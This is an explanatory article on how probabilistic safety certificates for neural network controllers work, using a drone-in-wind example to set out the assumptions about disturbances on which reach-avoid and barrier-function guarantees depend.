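# The disturbance assumptions behind probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers

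## What a probabilistic safety certificate claims

A neural feedback loop is a physical system controlled by a neural network. At every time step, the network reads the system's state (for example, its position and speed) and sets the control input. The system then moves to a new state under that input and any disturbances acting on it. Engineers usually train such networks by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect a reward. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) points out that most reinforcement learning aims only at good average performance, and a controller can achieve that and still crash occasionally. Researchers in control theory and formal verification therefore try to prove, for a given network and a mathematical model of the system, that the system behaves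 as required with at least a stated probability. The proof relies on a certificate, which is a function of the state with properties that a computer can check.

In discrete time the loop follows the equation

x(t+1) = f(x(t), policy(x(t)), w(t))

where x(t) is the state at step t, policy is the neural network, and f is the dynamics, meaning the physics that turns the present state and input into the next state. The last term, w(t), is the disturbance: the input that the controller does not choose, such as a wind gust or a sensor error. The disturbance is random, and the model gives it a probability distribution, the noise law.

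For example, a small drone might have to stay in a four-metre-wide lane in wind. The state is the drone's sideways distance from the centre line and its sideways speed. Ten times a second, the network takes both as input and sets the drone's tilt. The disturbance w(t) is the wind's sideways push during that tenth of a second. The drone enters the lane within a metre of the centre line (the initial set) and should settle into a narrow band around the line (the target set) without touching the lane's edge (the unsafe set).

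The reach-avoid probability is the chance that the drone reaches the target set at some time without entering an unsafe state on the way. A certificate with threshold p proves that this probability is at least p from every state in the initial set, including the worst. It does not cover what happens after arrival, and Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that a system may reach its target and later leave it. A 99% reach-avoid certificate therefore covers the drone only until it settles onto the centre line, and the rest of the flight needs a certificate for safety alone.

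### Why simulation is not enough

The obvious way to estimate the probability of failure is to simulate many flights of the drone and count the failures. If the true chance of failure is q, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − q)^n, which drops below 5% once q exceeds roughly 3/n. A thousand runs without a failure therefore support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the chance of failure is below about 0.3%. Supporting a claim of one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million runs without a failure.

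A simulation estimate covers one starting state, and the initial set contains infinitely many. The reach-avoid event also has no deadline, but a simulation has to stop at some point, and a run in which the drone has neither arrived nor crashed by then is inconclusive. Žikelić and colleagues point out that earlier methods that guarantee each action only up to a sampling error give weaker guarantees over long runs, because the error accumulates from state to state. Simulation can give a good estimate of the probability, but it does not prove a bound that holds from every starting state and for all time.

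### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

The proof behind a certificate uses a supermartingale, which is a random sequence whose expected next value, given its history so far, is no larger than its present value. An example is the money held by a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. She may win a lot on some nights, but the amount she can expect to have after the next bet is never more than she has now.

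Suppose she starts with 1 coin and can never go into debt. How likely is it that she ever holds 10? Ville's inequality gives the answer: at most 1/10. In general, for a supermartingale X that is never negative and any level L above zero,

P(X ever reaches L) ≤ E[X(0)] / L

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as she holds L or more. Stopping early cannot make an unfavourable game favourable, so her expected holding is still at most what she started with. It is also at least L times the probability that she reaches L, because she holds zero or more in every other case. Dividing by L shows that the probability of her ever reaching L is at most her starting amount divided by L. This is useful here because the bound covers her highest holding over unlimited play, rather than her holding at one particular time.

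Cao and colleagues trace the use of barrier-like functions for stochastic systems back to this inequality. The method requires a function of the drone's state that behaves like the gambler's money and must become large before the drone can crash.

### The four conditions and what follows from them

Žikelić and colleagues call their version of such a function a reach-avoid supermartingale, or RASM. It is a continuous function V that gives every state a number and meets four conditions:

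1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 for every initial state.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) for every unsafe state.
4. There is some ε > 0 such that, at every state outside the target set where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V at the next step is at most V(x) − ε.

The fourth, the expected-decrease condition, requires V to go down on average under the noise law, though it may go up on any particular step.

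The proof that these conditions imply the claim uses a score X(t) for a drone that starts at state x(0). The score equals V(x(t)) until the drone reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p). From then on, the score is 0 if the drone reached the target first and 1/(1 − p) if V reached that value first.

This score is a supermartingale. Once it has frozen it no longer changes, so only the steps before that matter. There, condition 4 makes V fall by at least ε on average, and the score can only do better than V, since freezing replaces V with a number that is no larger. (The noise law enters at this step: condition 4 averages over w(t) under that one law, whatever the wind did a moment ago.)

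Ville's inequality now applies with the level 1/(1 − p). It gives

P(score ever reaches 1/(1 − p)) ≤ V(x(0)) × (1 − p) ≤ 1 − p

where the last step uses condition 2. By condition 3 the drone cannot be in an unsafe state unless V is at least 1/(1 − p) there. So a crash would require V to grow from at most 1 by a factor of 1/(1 − p), against a steady downward pull, and that happens with probability at most 1 − p.

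This covers avoiding unsafe states but not reaching the target, since a drone could stay between the centre line and the edge forever. The ε in condition 4 rules this out, because a score that loses at least ε per step on average and cannot go below zero must eventually freeze. Summing the losses shows that the expected number of steps before it freezes is at most V(x(0))/ε. With ε = 0.01 and a start at V = 1, the drone takes at most 100 steps on average, or ten seconds. The score therefore ends, with probability 1, at either 0 or 1/(1 − p). A score of 0 means that the drone reached the target without entering an unsafe state on the way. Since the score ends at 1/(1 − p) with probability at most 1 − p, it ends at 0 with probability at least p.

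*A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) separates these two halves of the proof and notes that the safety half already works with ε = 0. Dropping the target set and setting ε to 0 leaves a stochastic barrier function, the older kind of certificate for safety alone.

Now put in p = 0.9. The level 1/(1 − p) is then 10, so V must be at most 1 where the drone starts and at least 10 at the edge of the lane. Say the drone is at a state with V = 2, and the noise law allows for calm air with probability 0.7, a breeze with probability 0.25 and a gust with probability 0.05. Calm air would take V down to 1, the breeze would leave it at 2, and the gust would throw it up to 8. The expected next value is

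0.7 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 1.6

which is 0.4 less than 2, so this state passes, even though one step in twenty quadruples V. (The 1.6 is of course only as good as the three probabilities that went into it.) If every other state outside the target with V up to 10 passes too, a drone that starts at V = 1 gets to 10 with probability at most 1/10, and the certificate holds at 90%. A drone that starts nearer the centre line, at V = 0.3, does better: its failure bound is 0.3/10, or 3%. Both numbers are bounds and not estimates. The true failure rate of the modelled drone may be much lower, and nothing in the certificate tells how much lower.

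V must also have a value wherever the wind can put the drone. The theorem of Žikelić and colleagues assumes that the system never leaves the region where V is defined, but Cao and colleagues warn that for many systems the only such region is the whole space. If the system can leave the region, the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold unless V is also at least 1/(1 − p) everywhere outside it. Gaussian wind, for example, can produce a push of any size, so it can carry the drone out of any bounded region, and the certificate then has to count every such exit as a failure.

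### Certificates for a fixed number of steps

For safety alone, a useful guarantee over an unlimited horizon is often impossible. Cao and colleagues observe that if the disturbance is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded, the system eventually leaves the safe set with probability 1. No valid certificate can then guarantee a probability above zero of staying safe for all time. But the drone's operator only wants to know whether it will stay in its lane for a limited time, such as the next ten minutes.

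The finite-horizon form of the stochastic barrier function answers that. Take a function B that is never negative and is at least some fixed level on every unsafe state. Instead of requiring its expected value to fall, allow it to rise by at most c per step while the drone is safe. Over N steps,

P(failure within N steps) ≤ (B(x(0)) + cN) / level

This is Ville's inequality again, applied to the sum of B and an allowance that starts at cN and falls by c at every step. The sum is a supermartingale up to the moment of failure, because B is expected to grow by at most c per step. It starts at B(x(0)) + cN, and it must reach the level before the drone can be in an unsafe state.

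The drawback is that the bound gets worse with time. With a level of 1, B(x(0)) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the failure bound for one minute of flight (600 steps) is 0.01 + 0.06, or 7%. For ten minutes (6,000 steps) it is 61%. After sixteen and a half minutes it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything, although the drone may still be flying safely. A finite-horizon certificate is therefore incomplete without its horizon N.

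Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, trained neural networks to serve as B in this form. On a model of a vehicle, they certified a safety probability of 87%, where the established method, which searches among polynomials, either returned a bound of 0% or failed for computational reasons. The 0% bound meant only that the method found no polynomial that could prove a higher probability of safety, not that the vehicle was certain to crash.

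### How a verifier checks the decrease

The expected-decrease condition has to hold at infinitely many states, and there is no known formula for the average output of a neural network over random inputs. Žikelić and colleagues get around both problems with a grid, spaced so that every state lies within a small distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point, the verifier divides the range of disturbances into cells, computes an upper bound on V at the next step for each cell, weights each bound by the cell's probability, and adds the results to get an upper bound on the expected next value of V. It then checks that this bound is below V(x) − τK, where K comes from the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the policy and V (a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes). The margin τK covers the largest possible error from checking only grid points,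 so passing at every grid point proves that the condition also holds at the states between them. With K = 50 and τ = 0.001, for example, V has to fall by more than 0.05 on average at every grid point. If a point fails, the program refines the grid or returns the point to the training procedure as a counterexample, and the loop of training and checking starts again.

### The probabilities certified so far

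Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks, with a time limit of three hours. The simplest was a linear system with two state variables and noise from a triangular distribution, which moved the first variable by at most 0.01 per step. The others were an inverted pendulum and an agent that had to get past two obstacles. The highest thresholds they could certify were 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%. They also adapted an earlier type of certificate for comparison, which gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and failed on the third. The certified threshold therefore depends on the proof technique as well as the controller.

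These figures stop in the low nineties because of condition 3, which requires V to climb from 1 to 1/(1 − p) between the initial and the unsafe states. If those are one unit apart, V must reach a slope of at least 9 for p = 0.9, and at least 999,999 for p = 0.999999. A steep V has a large K, which requires an impossibly fine grid. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024; published at the verification conference CAV in 2025) takes the logarithm of the conditions instead. The new function only has to climb from 0 to log(1/(1 − p)), which is about 13.8 for p = 0.999999. Its exponential is an ordinary RASM, so the proof above still applies. In one worked example at p = 0.9999, the new check works with a grid more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. The paper also computes tighter Lipschitz constants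 for the networks.

| Task | State variables | Žikelić and colleagues | Badings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 93.3% | 99.9999% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 92.1% | 99.9999% |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 90.4% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | not tried | 99.9999% |
| Triple integrator | 3 | not tried | 99.9999% |
| Planar robot | 3 | not tried | 99.99% |
| Preliminary test | 4 | not tried | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 runs |

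The highest threshold that Badings and colleagues attempted was 99.9999%. On the tasks with two state variables, reaching it took under three minutes on average, not counting the initial training of the policy. Adding state variables makes this harder because the grid grows exponentially with their number. With four, half of the runs did not finish within the 90 minutes that the successful runs needed, and a full model of a quadrotor has twelve.

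All of these tasks were also simulations in which the experimenters chose the noise distribution, so it was correct by construction, whereas the distribution for a drone in real wind has to be estimated.

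## Listing what a certificate assumes about the disturbance

Papers on certificates rarely list their assumptions about the disturbance in one place. Usually one appears in the sentence that introduces the noise, another in the description of the verifier, and another in one step of the proof. Some appear only in the notation. Anyone who wants to know whether a certificate applies to a real drone therefore has to collect them line by line from the paper or the tool's documentation.

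These are the assumptions to look for, where u(t) is the control input, d is the probability distribution of the noise, and A is any set of disturbance values.

| Assumption | In symbols | How real wind could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Known law | w(t) ~ d, with a formula for d | The engineers guessed how often gusts occur |
| Identical distribution | P(w(t) in A) = d(A) at every t | The wind picks up in the afternoon |
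| Independence over time | P(w(t) in A, given w(0), …, w(t−1)) = P(w(t) in A) | A gust lasts two seconds, or twenty steps |
| Independence between components | d = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ | The same gust pushes the drone sideways and down |
| Bounded support | size of w(t) ≤ r with probability 1 | A gust exceeds r |
| Light tails | E[exp(s·w(t))] is finite for small s | Extreme gusts are far more common than the law allows |
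| Additive structure | x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t) | The push depends on how far the drone is tilted |
| No dependence on state or controller | P(w(t) in A, given x(t), u(t)) = d(A) | A wall near the lane's edge throws the propellers' own air back |

Disturbances are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when those at different times are independent and all have the same distribution. The components of a single disturbance may still depend on each other. Every bounded distribution has light tails, but some light-tailed distributions, such as the Gaussian, are unbounded.

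Whether some of these assumptions hold depends on which quantity the model uses as the disturbance. Suppose w(t) is the wind's push on the drone. A tilted drone catches more wind, so the push depends on the control input. If w(t) is instead the wind speed, and f computes the push from the wind speed and the tilt, the controller no longer influences w(t). But the disturbance is then no longer additive, which rules out some methods.

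### Reading a paper line by line

The paper in which Žikelić and colleagues introduced the RASM is a good first example. Its system equation puts the disturbance inside f, so the method does not require additive noise. Each disturbance comes from "a specified probability distribution d", so the distribution must be known. Writing it as plain d also implies that it does not change over time, which would require a time index, and does not depend on the state or the control input, which would require d(x, u).

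The paper relies on independence over time but never states it as an assumption. It says that the system "induces a Markov process", meaning a process whose future depends on its past only through the present state. If gusts lasted several steps, the drone's position and speed would not be enough to predict its next state, and the process would not be Markov.

The description of the verifier contains one more condition: d must either have bounded support or be a product of independent one-dimensional laws. The verifier works with finitely many cells of disturbances, and cells of finite size cannot cover an unbounded range. With independent components there is a way around this. The verifier replaces each component by the probability of drawing a value no larger than it, which is always a number between 0 and 1 and is uniformly distributed if the component's law is continuous. For Gaussian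 wind, a push two standard deviations above the mean becomes 0.977. The cell from 0.99 to 1 then covers every push beyond about 2.33 standard deviations, however large, and the bound on V for that cell has to hold for all of them. (Correlated Gaussian components are not an obstacle in principle, because an engineer can write them as mixtures of independent ones and move the mixing into f.)

Badings and colleagues, who certify the logarithm of a RASM, are stricter about size and require the noise space to be compact, which here means closed and bounded. A user with Gaussian wind therefore has to cut off the tails first. A Gaussian push lands more than four standard deviations from its mean with probability 0.000063, so a one-minute flight of 600 steps has a 3.7% chance of at least one such push. A 99.9999% certificate for wind truncated at four standard deviations does not cover those flights.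 Cutting at six standard deviations lowers the chance to about one in a million, the same size as the certified failure probability, so the user should still add the two probabilities.

The assumption about time is easier to spot in the more recent *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026), which calls the disturbance i.i.d. in the sentence that introduces it. Its certificate is a function of the state and the number of steps left, and it gives a lower bound on the chance of success. The proof works backwards from the end of the flight, using the fact that the chance of success with k steps left is the average, over the next state, of the chance with k − 1 steps left. Each step has its own condition, so the argument would still work if the disturbance had a different distribution at each step, provided the engineers knew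 the schedule in advance. Independence matters more than identical distribution, because if gusts lasted for several steps, the chance of success would depend on the wind as well as on the drone's state.

The same sentence also requires the law to have a closed-form moment generating function, the quantity E[exp(s·w)] in the table's row on light tails. Mazouz and colleagues search for polynomial certificates, and the average of a polynomial depends only on the moments of the noise (its mean, mean square, mean cube and so on), which can be computed from this function. The requirement also excludes every heavy-tailed law, because the function is finite around zero only if the tails fall off at least exponentially.

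Reachability methods for sub-Gaussian noise do without a full law. They compute a region that contains the state with high probability at a given time, and from the noise they need only a mean of zero and a constant σ such that

E[exp(s·w(t))] ≤ exp(s²σ²/2) for every s

Any distribution that satisfies this condition has tails at least as light as those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The user no longer has to know the shape of the distribution, but still has to justify σ.

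### What the proof requires of the past

Independence over time is the assumption that wind most obviously breaks, so it matters exactly how the proof uses it. In Ville's inequality the expected next value is always the one given the whole history, so for a RASM the proof needs the following at every step before the drone arrives or V reaches 1/(1 − p):

E[V(x(t+1)), given everything up to step t] ≤ V(x(t)) − ε

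The verifier, however, averages over the fixed law d at each state, without conditioning on the history. In their proof, Žikelić and colleagues start from the expectation given all states so far, then replace it with the average under d. This replacement is valid if the conditional law of the disturbance, meaning its distribution given everything that has happened so far, is always d. I.i.d. noise with law d guarantees this because each disturbance is independent of the past.

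*A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2024) takes the same step explicitly. It describes the system by a stochastic kernel, a rule that takes the present state and returns the distribution of the next one, and justifies this by the noise being i.i.d. Without that assumption, the rule would need the history as an input.

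The proof requires V to fall by ε on average at each step, under every conditional law of the disturbance that can actually occur. That law may change from step to step and depend on past gusts, so i.i.d. noise is sufficient for the proof but not necessary.

The earlier drone example shows both sides of this. From V = 2, calm air, a breeze and a gust led to V = 1, 2 and 8, and probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 gave an expected next value of 1.6. Now let gusts cluster a little, so that just after a gust the probabilities are 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08. The expected next value is then

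0.65 × 1 + 0.27 × 2 + 0.08 × 8 = 1.83

which is still below 2. The wind is no longer independent over time, but this state still passes with ε up to 0.17. If gusts cluster strongly, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after a gust, the result is different:

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4

V now rises on average just after a gust, when the drone is likely to be off course already, so the proof fails here.

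A count of gusts over a whole day may not reveal that they cluster. If a gust follows a gust with probability 0.3 and follows anything else with probability 0.037, gusts still make up 5% of all steps. With matching probabilities for calm air and breezes, the overall frequencies are the noise law's 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and the expected next value, averaged over all histories, is still 1.6. A histogram of the wind would therefore match a noise law under which the certificate is valid, although the certificate's proof does not apply to that wind.

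### Certificates built from samples of the noise

Engineers seldom have a formula for the disturbance's probability distribution, and several groups have developed certificates that use recorded disturbances instead. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings to certify safety over a fixed number of steps. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory for guarantees that hold with a stated confidence. These methods don't assume that the distribution is known, but they keep most of the other assumptions.

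One of their two methods uses a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe set. It requires that, for every recorded disturbance and every safe state, h at the next step is at least 0.99 times its present value. A drone in the region where h is positive would then stay in that region under any of the recorded disturbances. What about a disturbance that is not in the record? A theorem from scenario optimisation, the study of optimisation problems with randomly sampled constraints, answers this if h is linear in its m adjustable coefficients. With M samples, where

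M ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m)

a new disturbance breaks the requirement with probability at most ε, and this holds with confidence 1 − δ. (This ε is a failure probability, not the decrease in the RASM condition.) Over k steps, the probability of staying in the region is then at least (1 − ε)^k. In one example with ε = 0.01, Wu and colleagues certify five steps at 95.09%, with 99.9% confidence.

Five steps cover half a second of the drone's flight. Its state has two variables, and a polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 coefficients, so ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 require 4,382 samples. Over a one-minute flight of 600 steps, the bound falls to 0.99^600, which is only 0.2%. A bound of 99% for the minute requires an ε of about 0.0000167 and about 2.6 million samples. Recording them at ten readings per second would take 73 hours.

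The samples also have to be independent, and two readings taken a tenth of a second apart in the same gust are not. If the engineers wait ten seconds between readings, so that each comes from a different gust, the recording takes about 300 days.

Spacing out the readings makes the samples roughly independent, but the drone still flies through gusts that last many steps, which the paper's i.i.d. assumption rules out. This certificate can still give a bound for such gusts, provided each disturbance, considered on its own, follows the sampled distribution. Its requirement covers all safe states at once, so the theorem's ε bounds the probability of a disturbance that would violate the requirement at even one safe state. The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of meeting such a disturbance in k steps is at most kε,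 even if the disturbances depend on each other. For the drone this gives 600 × 0.0000167, or 1%, almost exactly the bound under independence.

The second method of Wu and colleagues is closer to a stochastic barrier function. It replaces the expected value of the certificate with its average over the samples, plus a margin τ for sampling error. This is less demanding than protecting against every recorded disturbance, and it can produce a certificate where the first method finds none. But the guarantee is weaker because it covers only one step and its confidence applies to each state separately. The samples may be misleading at some states and not others, so 99.9% confidence at each state doesn't give 99.9% confidence that the guarantee holds at every state a flight passes through. Wu and colleagues leave the extension to several steps for future work.

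Both methods require a bounded disturbance and exact knowledge of the dynamics f. The method of Mathiesen and colleagues does not need a bound, but the noise must be additive and have a probability density. This excludes a disturbance that is exactly zero part of the time, such as the error of a sensor that fails intermittently. Additive noise makes the samples easy to obtain because engineers can measure the state before and after a step and subtract f's prediction from the second measurement. Any error in f also enters the samples this way and looks like part of the disturbance.

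### What the confidence level means

A certificate built from samples has two probabilities. The safety probability concerns the disturbances in a future flight, and the confidence 1 − δ concerns the samples, which might by chance contain too few gusts.

If 100,000 teams each record their own samples and run the procedure with δ = 0.001, on average at most 100 of them will accept a false certificate. But the probability that an accepted certificate is true can be lower than 99.9%, because some teams may not get a certificate. If the task is hard and only 1,000 teams get one, 100 false certificates would be a tenth of those accepted.

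A team that wants a single figure for the risk before collecting any samples can add δ to the certified failure probability. At 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.1% and the total can't be lower than that, so a safety probability of 99.9999% is much less impressive than it looks. In scenario optimisation, reducing δ takes relatively few extra samples, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. In the drone example with ε = 0.01, reducing δ from 0.001 to one in a billion raises the number from 4,382 to 7,145. Mathiesen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method based on sample averages, which needs samples in proportion to 1/δ and would therefore need a million times as many for the same reduction.

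The stated confidence also depends on a valid statistical argument. Wu and colleagues point out that several earlier papers on sampled certificates take an error bound that holds for a certificate chosen before seeing the data and apply it to one chosen using the data. An optimiser that searches through many candidates tends to pick one that performs better on the samples than it would on new data, so the bound needs to hold for all the candidates at once. No choice of δ accounts for the possibility that the wind has changed since the recording.

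### The methods side by side

| Method | Noise law | Over time | Size and shape of the noise | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASM (Žikelić and colleagues) | Known | Independent, by implication | Bounded, or independent components | Known, Lipschitz continuous |
| Logarithmic RASM (Badings and colleagues) | Known | Independent, by implication | Bounded | Known, Lipschitz continuous |
| Time-varying certificate (Mazouz and colleagues) | Known | I.i.d., stated | Closed-form moment generating function | Known, polynomial |
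| Sub-Gaussian reachability | Only σ known | Tail bound must hold given the history | Sub-Gaussian, mean zero | Known |
| Sampled barrier functions (Wu and colleagues) | Unknown, i.i.d. samples | I.i.d., stated | Bounded | Known, continuous |
| Sampled barrier functions (Mathiesen and colleagues) | Unknown, i.i.d. samples | I.i.d., stated | Has a density | Known, additive noise |

The entries in the time column vary least. Using samples in place of a known law means assuming that the samples are independent and come from the law that will apply in flight. The entry "polynomial" matters for neural feedback loops because a typical neural network is not a polynomial. Mazouz and colleagues suggest handling non-polynomial dynamics by enclosing them between simpler functions.

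### Where the benchmark noise came from

Žikelić and colleagues used the same triangular distribution for the disturbance in all three tasks. Its density is highest at zero and falls linearly to zero at −1 and 1, and a scaling factor sets the size of the disturbance. The factor is 0.05 in the collision avoidance task, where the arena is two units wide. The distribution is bounded, symmetric and easy to divide into cells. The paper gives its formula but mentions no measurements behind it.

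Wu and colleagues also use textbook distributions in their three main examples: a Beta distribution scaled to lie between −0.6 and 0.6, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.15 cut off at −1 and 1, and a uniform distribution between −1.5 and 1.5. These distributions are unknown only in the sense that the certification procedure does not use their formulas. A random number generator supplied the samples, so they were independent and correctly distributed by construction.

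The choice of noise probably also affected the results. In the first two examples, the limits of the noise lie more than six standard deviations from its mean, so values near them almost never occur. A worst-case method, which must still protect against those values, certified 45% of the safe set in the first example and nothing in the second. The method that protects only against recorded disturbances certified 65% in the first example, at ε = 0.01, and 73% in the second, at ε = 0.1. In the third example, where values near the limits are as common as any others, that method found no certificate even at ε = 0.99. The three systems also differ, so the noise may not fully explain these results. The averaging method did work in the third example. Its allowed rise per step was 0.048, compared with 0.038 when the researchers gave it the true noise distribution. The difference of 0.01 is the margin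 τ they had set for sampling error.

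## How much error in the noise law a certified probability tolerates

Any noise law fitted to real wind will be slightly wrong. It may give gusts the wrong probability or slightly understate the strength of every push. Either error can mean that, under the real wind, the certificate's expected value rises at states where the verifier found that it falls. The resulting loss in the certified probability depends on the size of the error, how it is measured, and the length of the flight.

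### Wrong probabilities

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For example, the distance is 0.001 if gusts occur in 5.1% of steps instead of the assumed 5%, calm air is rarer by the same amount, and the rest of the noise law is correct.

To see what such an error does over a whole flight, imagine two drones with the same controller and the same starting state. One flies in the real wind and the other in wind drawn from the noise law. If the two laws are a distance e apart, it is possible to draw both pushes together so that each drone gets a push with the right distribution and the two pushes are identical with probability 1 − e. Probabilists call this a coupling. As long as every pair of pushes has been identical, the drones are in the same state, so after N steps they are still together with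 probability at least (1 − e)^N. The real drone can fail only if the modelled drone fails too or the two have parted. Therefore

P(real drone fails within N steps) ≤ P(modelled drone fails within N steps) + 1 − (1 − e)^N

and the added term is never more than N × e.

The real wind does not have to be independent over time for this. At each step, e only has to bound the distance between the noise law and the conditional law of the real disturbance, whatever has happened so far. *On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves both the linear bound and the sharper one for laws that may depend on the entire history. (Its norm is twice the distance used here, so its formulas contain extra factors of two.)

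If a controller is certified to fail with probability at most one in a million over 100 steps, an error of e = 10⁻⁸ in the noise law doubles that bound to two in a million. At ten steps per second, an event with probability 10⁻⁸ per step happens about once in 116 days of continuous flight. Omitting a single kind of gust that rare from the noise law is enough to produce this error, and ruling out such a gust from flight data would take hundreds of millions of recorded steps.

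The next table gives the error per step at which N × e equals the certified failure probability.

| Certified failure probability | 100 steps (10 seconds) | 600 steps (1 minute) | 6,000 steps (10 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10⁻³ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01% | 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.0001% | 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A reach-avoid certificate has no N, but the two drones only need to stay together until the modelled one arrives or its certificate value reaches 1/(1 − p). At each step before then, they separate with probability at most e, so the probability that they separate at all is at most e times the expected number of those steps. For a RASM, that expected number is at most V(x(0))/ε, which is 100 in the earlier example with ε = 0.01, so the first column of the table applies. The calculation needs the expected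 time only for the modelled drone, not the real one.

It requires a value for ε. Badings and colleagues prove only that some positive ε exists. But their verifier compares two numbers at each grid point, and the smallest margin by which any point passes can serve as ε.

A certificate for safety alone over unlimited time has no such tolerance. If an unmodelled gust strikes with probability e at every step and always causes a crash, the drone eventually crashes, however small e is.

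### Pushes that are slightly off

Suppose the noise law contains three pushes (calm air, a breeze and a gust), and each real push moves the drone one millimetre further than the modelled one. No real push equals a modelled push, so the total variation distance is 1 and the coupling bound guarantees nothing, even though the flight hardly changes. The bound also guarantees nothing when engineers use a list of recorded pushes as the noise law, because a finite list is at distance 1 from every continuous distribution.

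The Wasserstein distance suits these cases better. It is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is one millimetre.

Let L_V be the Lipschitz constant of V, and L_w the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the disturbance. Changing a push by a distance r changes the next state by at most L_w × r, and so changes V there by at most L_V × L_w × r. If the probability moves an average distance W, the expected next value of V therefore changes by at most L_V × L_w × W. The expected-decrease condition still holds at a state x if

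L_V × L_w × W < slack at x

where the slack is V(x) minus the expected next value under the noise law. In the earlier example with V = 2 and an expected next value of 1.6, it is 0.4.

The certificate is valid for the real wind at the full threshold p if this inequality holds at every state that condition 4 covers and for every conditional law of the real wind, and if the wind never pushes the state outside the region where V is defined. An error below the limit therefore doesn't lower the certified probability, whereas the coupling bound lowers it for every error, however small.

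*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds such a tolerance into the certificate from the start by requiring it to hold for every noise law within a chosen Wasserstein distance of a nominal one.

A similar limit exists for total variation. Moving a probability of e from one push to another changes the expected next value by at most e times the gap between the highest and lowest next values. In the example, the next values run from 1 to 8, so the slack of 0.4 covers any error below 0.4/7, or about 0.057. The proof still works if V is capped at 1/(1 − p), and with that cap an error below slack × (1 − p) is harmless at any state. With p = 0.999999 and a slack of 0.01, this limit is again 10⁻⁸.

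### Why a higher certified probability can mean a smaller tolerance

A higher certified probability p needs a steeper V, so the same error in a push changes V more. When the drone's initial and unsafe sets are one metre apart, Badings and colleagues' lower bound on the slope is 1/(1 − p) − 1 for V and log(1/(1 − p)) for log V. The tolerances below are for a slack of 0.1, with each push measured by how far it displaces the drone, so that L_w = 1. They are the largest possible, because a real certificate may be steeper than the lower bound.

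| Certified probability | Least slope of V | Tolerance | Least slope of log V | Tolerance, logarithmic form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 11 mm | 2.3 | 43 mm |
| 99% | 99 | 1 mm | 4.6 | 22 mm |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 0.01 mm | 9.2 | 11 mm |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 0.0001 mm | 13.8 | 7 mm |

The tolerances in the first column are very small at high probabilities, but they are calculated from the steepest slope of V anywhere and a slack of only 0.1 everywhere. Slack varies between states. At a state where V is 100,000, the expected fall in one step could be several thousand, and V also has to be steep at such states. A fairer test compares the slack at each state with the slope of V over the states the drone can reach in the next step.

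The logarithmic form takes advantage of this because its decrease condition makes the expected value of V fall by a fixed fraction at every step, about 10% in the table, rather than by a fixed amount. If every push is off by at most r, log V at the next state is off by at most its slope times r, so the expected value of V changes by a factor of at most the exponential of that product. Badings and colleagues use the same argument to get from grid points to the states between them. However, r must now bound the error in every push, not just the average error, because the exponential magnifies rare large errors.

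Slack also lowers the probability that can be certified. Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, shows that the exact failure probability, as a function of the starting state, is itself a valid safety certificate. It meets the non-increase condition with equality, since the failure probability at a state equals the expected failure probability at the next state. The tightest safety certificate thus has no slack anywhere in the safe set, and an engineer who wants slack has to accept a certified probability somewhat below the true one. One way to get slack in a neural certificate is to train with a larger margin. The training loss of Badings and colleagues already includes small margins, so zero loss means that the sampled states satisfy the conditions strictly.

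### When the expected value starts to rise

If the slack runs out, the certificate's expected value can rise under the real law, and the finite-horizon bound for stochastic barrier functions then gives the damage. Take such a function B with a level of 1 and no expected rise under the noise law. Let B(x(0)) be 0.01, so that the certified failure probability is 1%, and suppose that under the real wind the expected value of B can rise by 0.001 per step. Over N = 100 steps the bound becomes

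0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.11

or eleven times the certified figure. After a minute it is 61%, and after 990 steps it reaches 100%.

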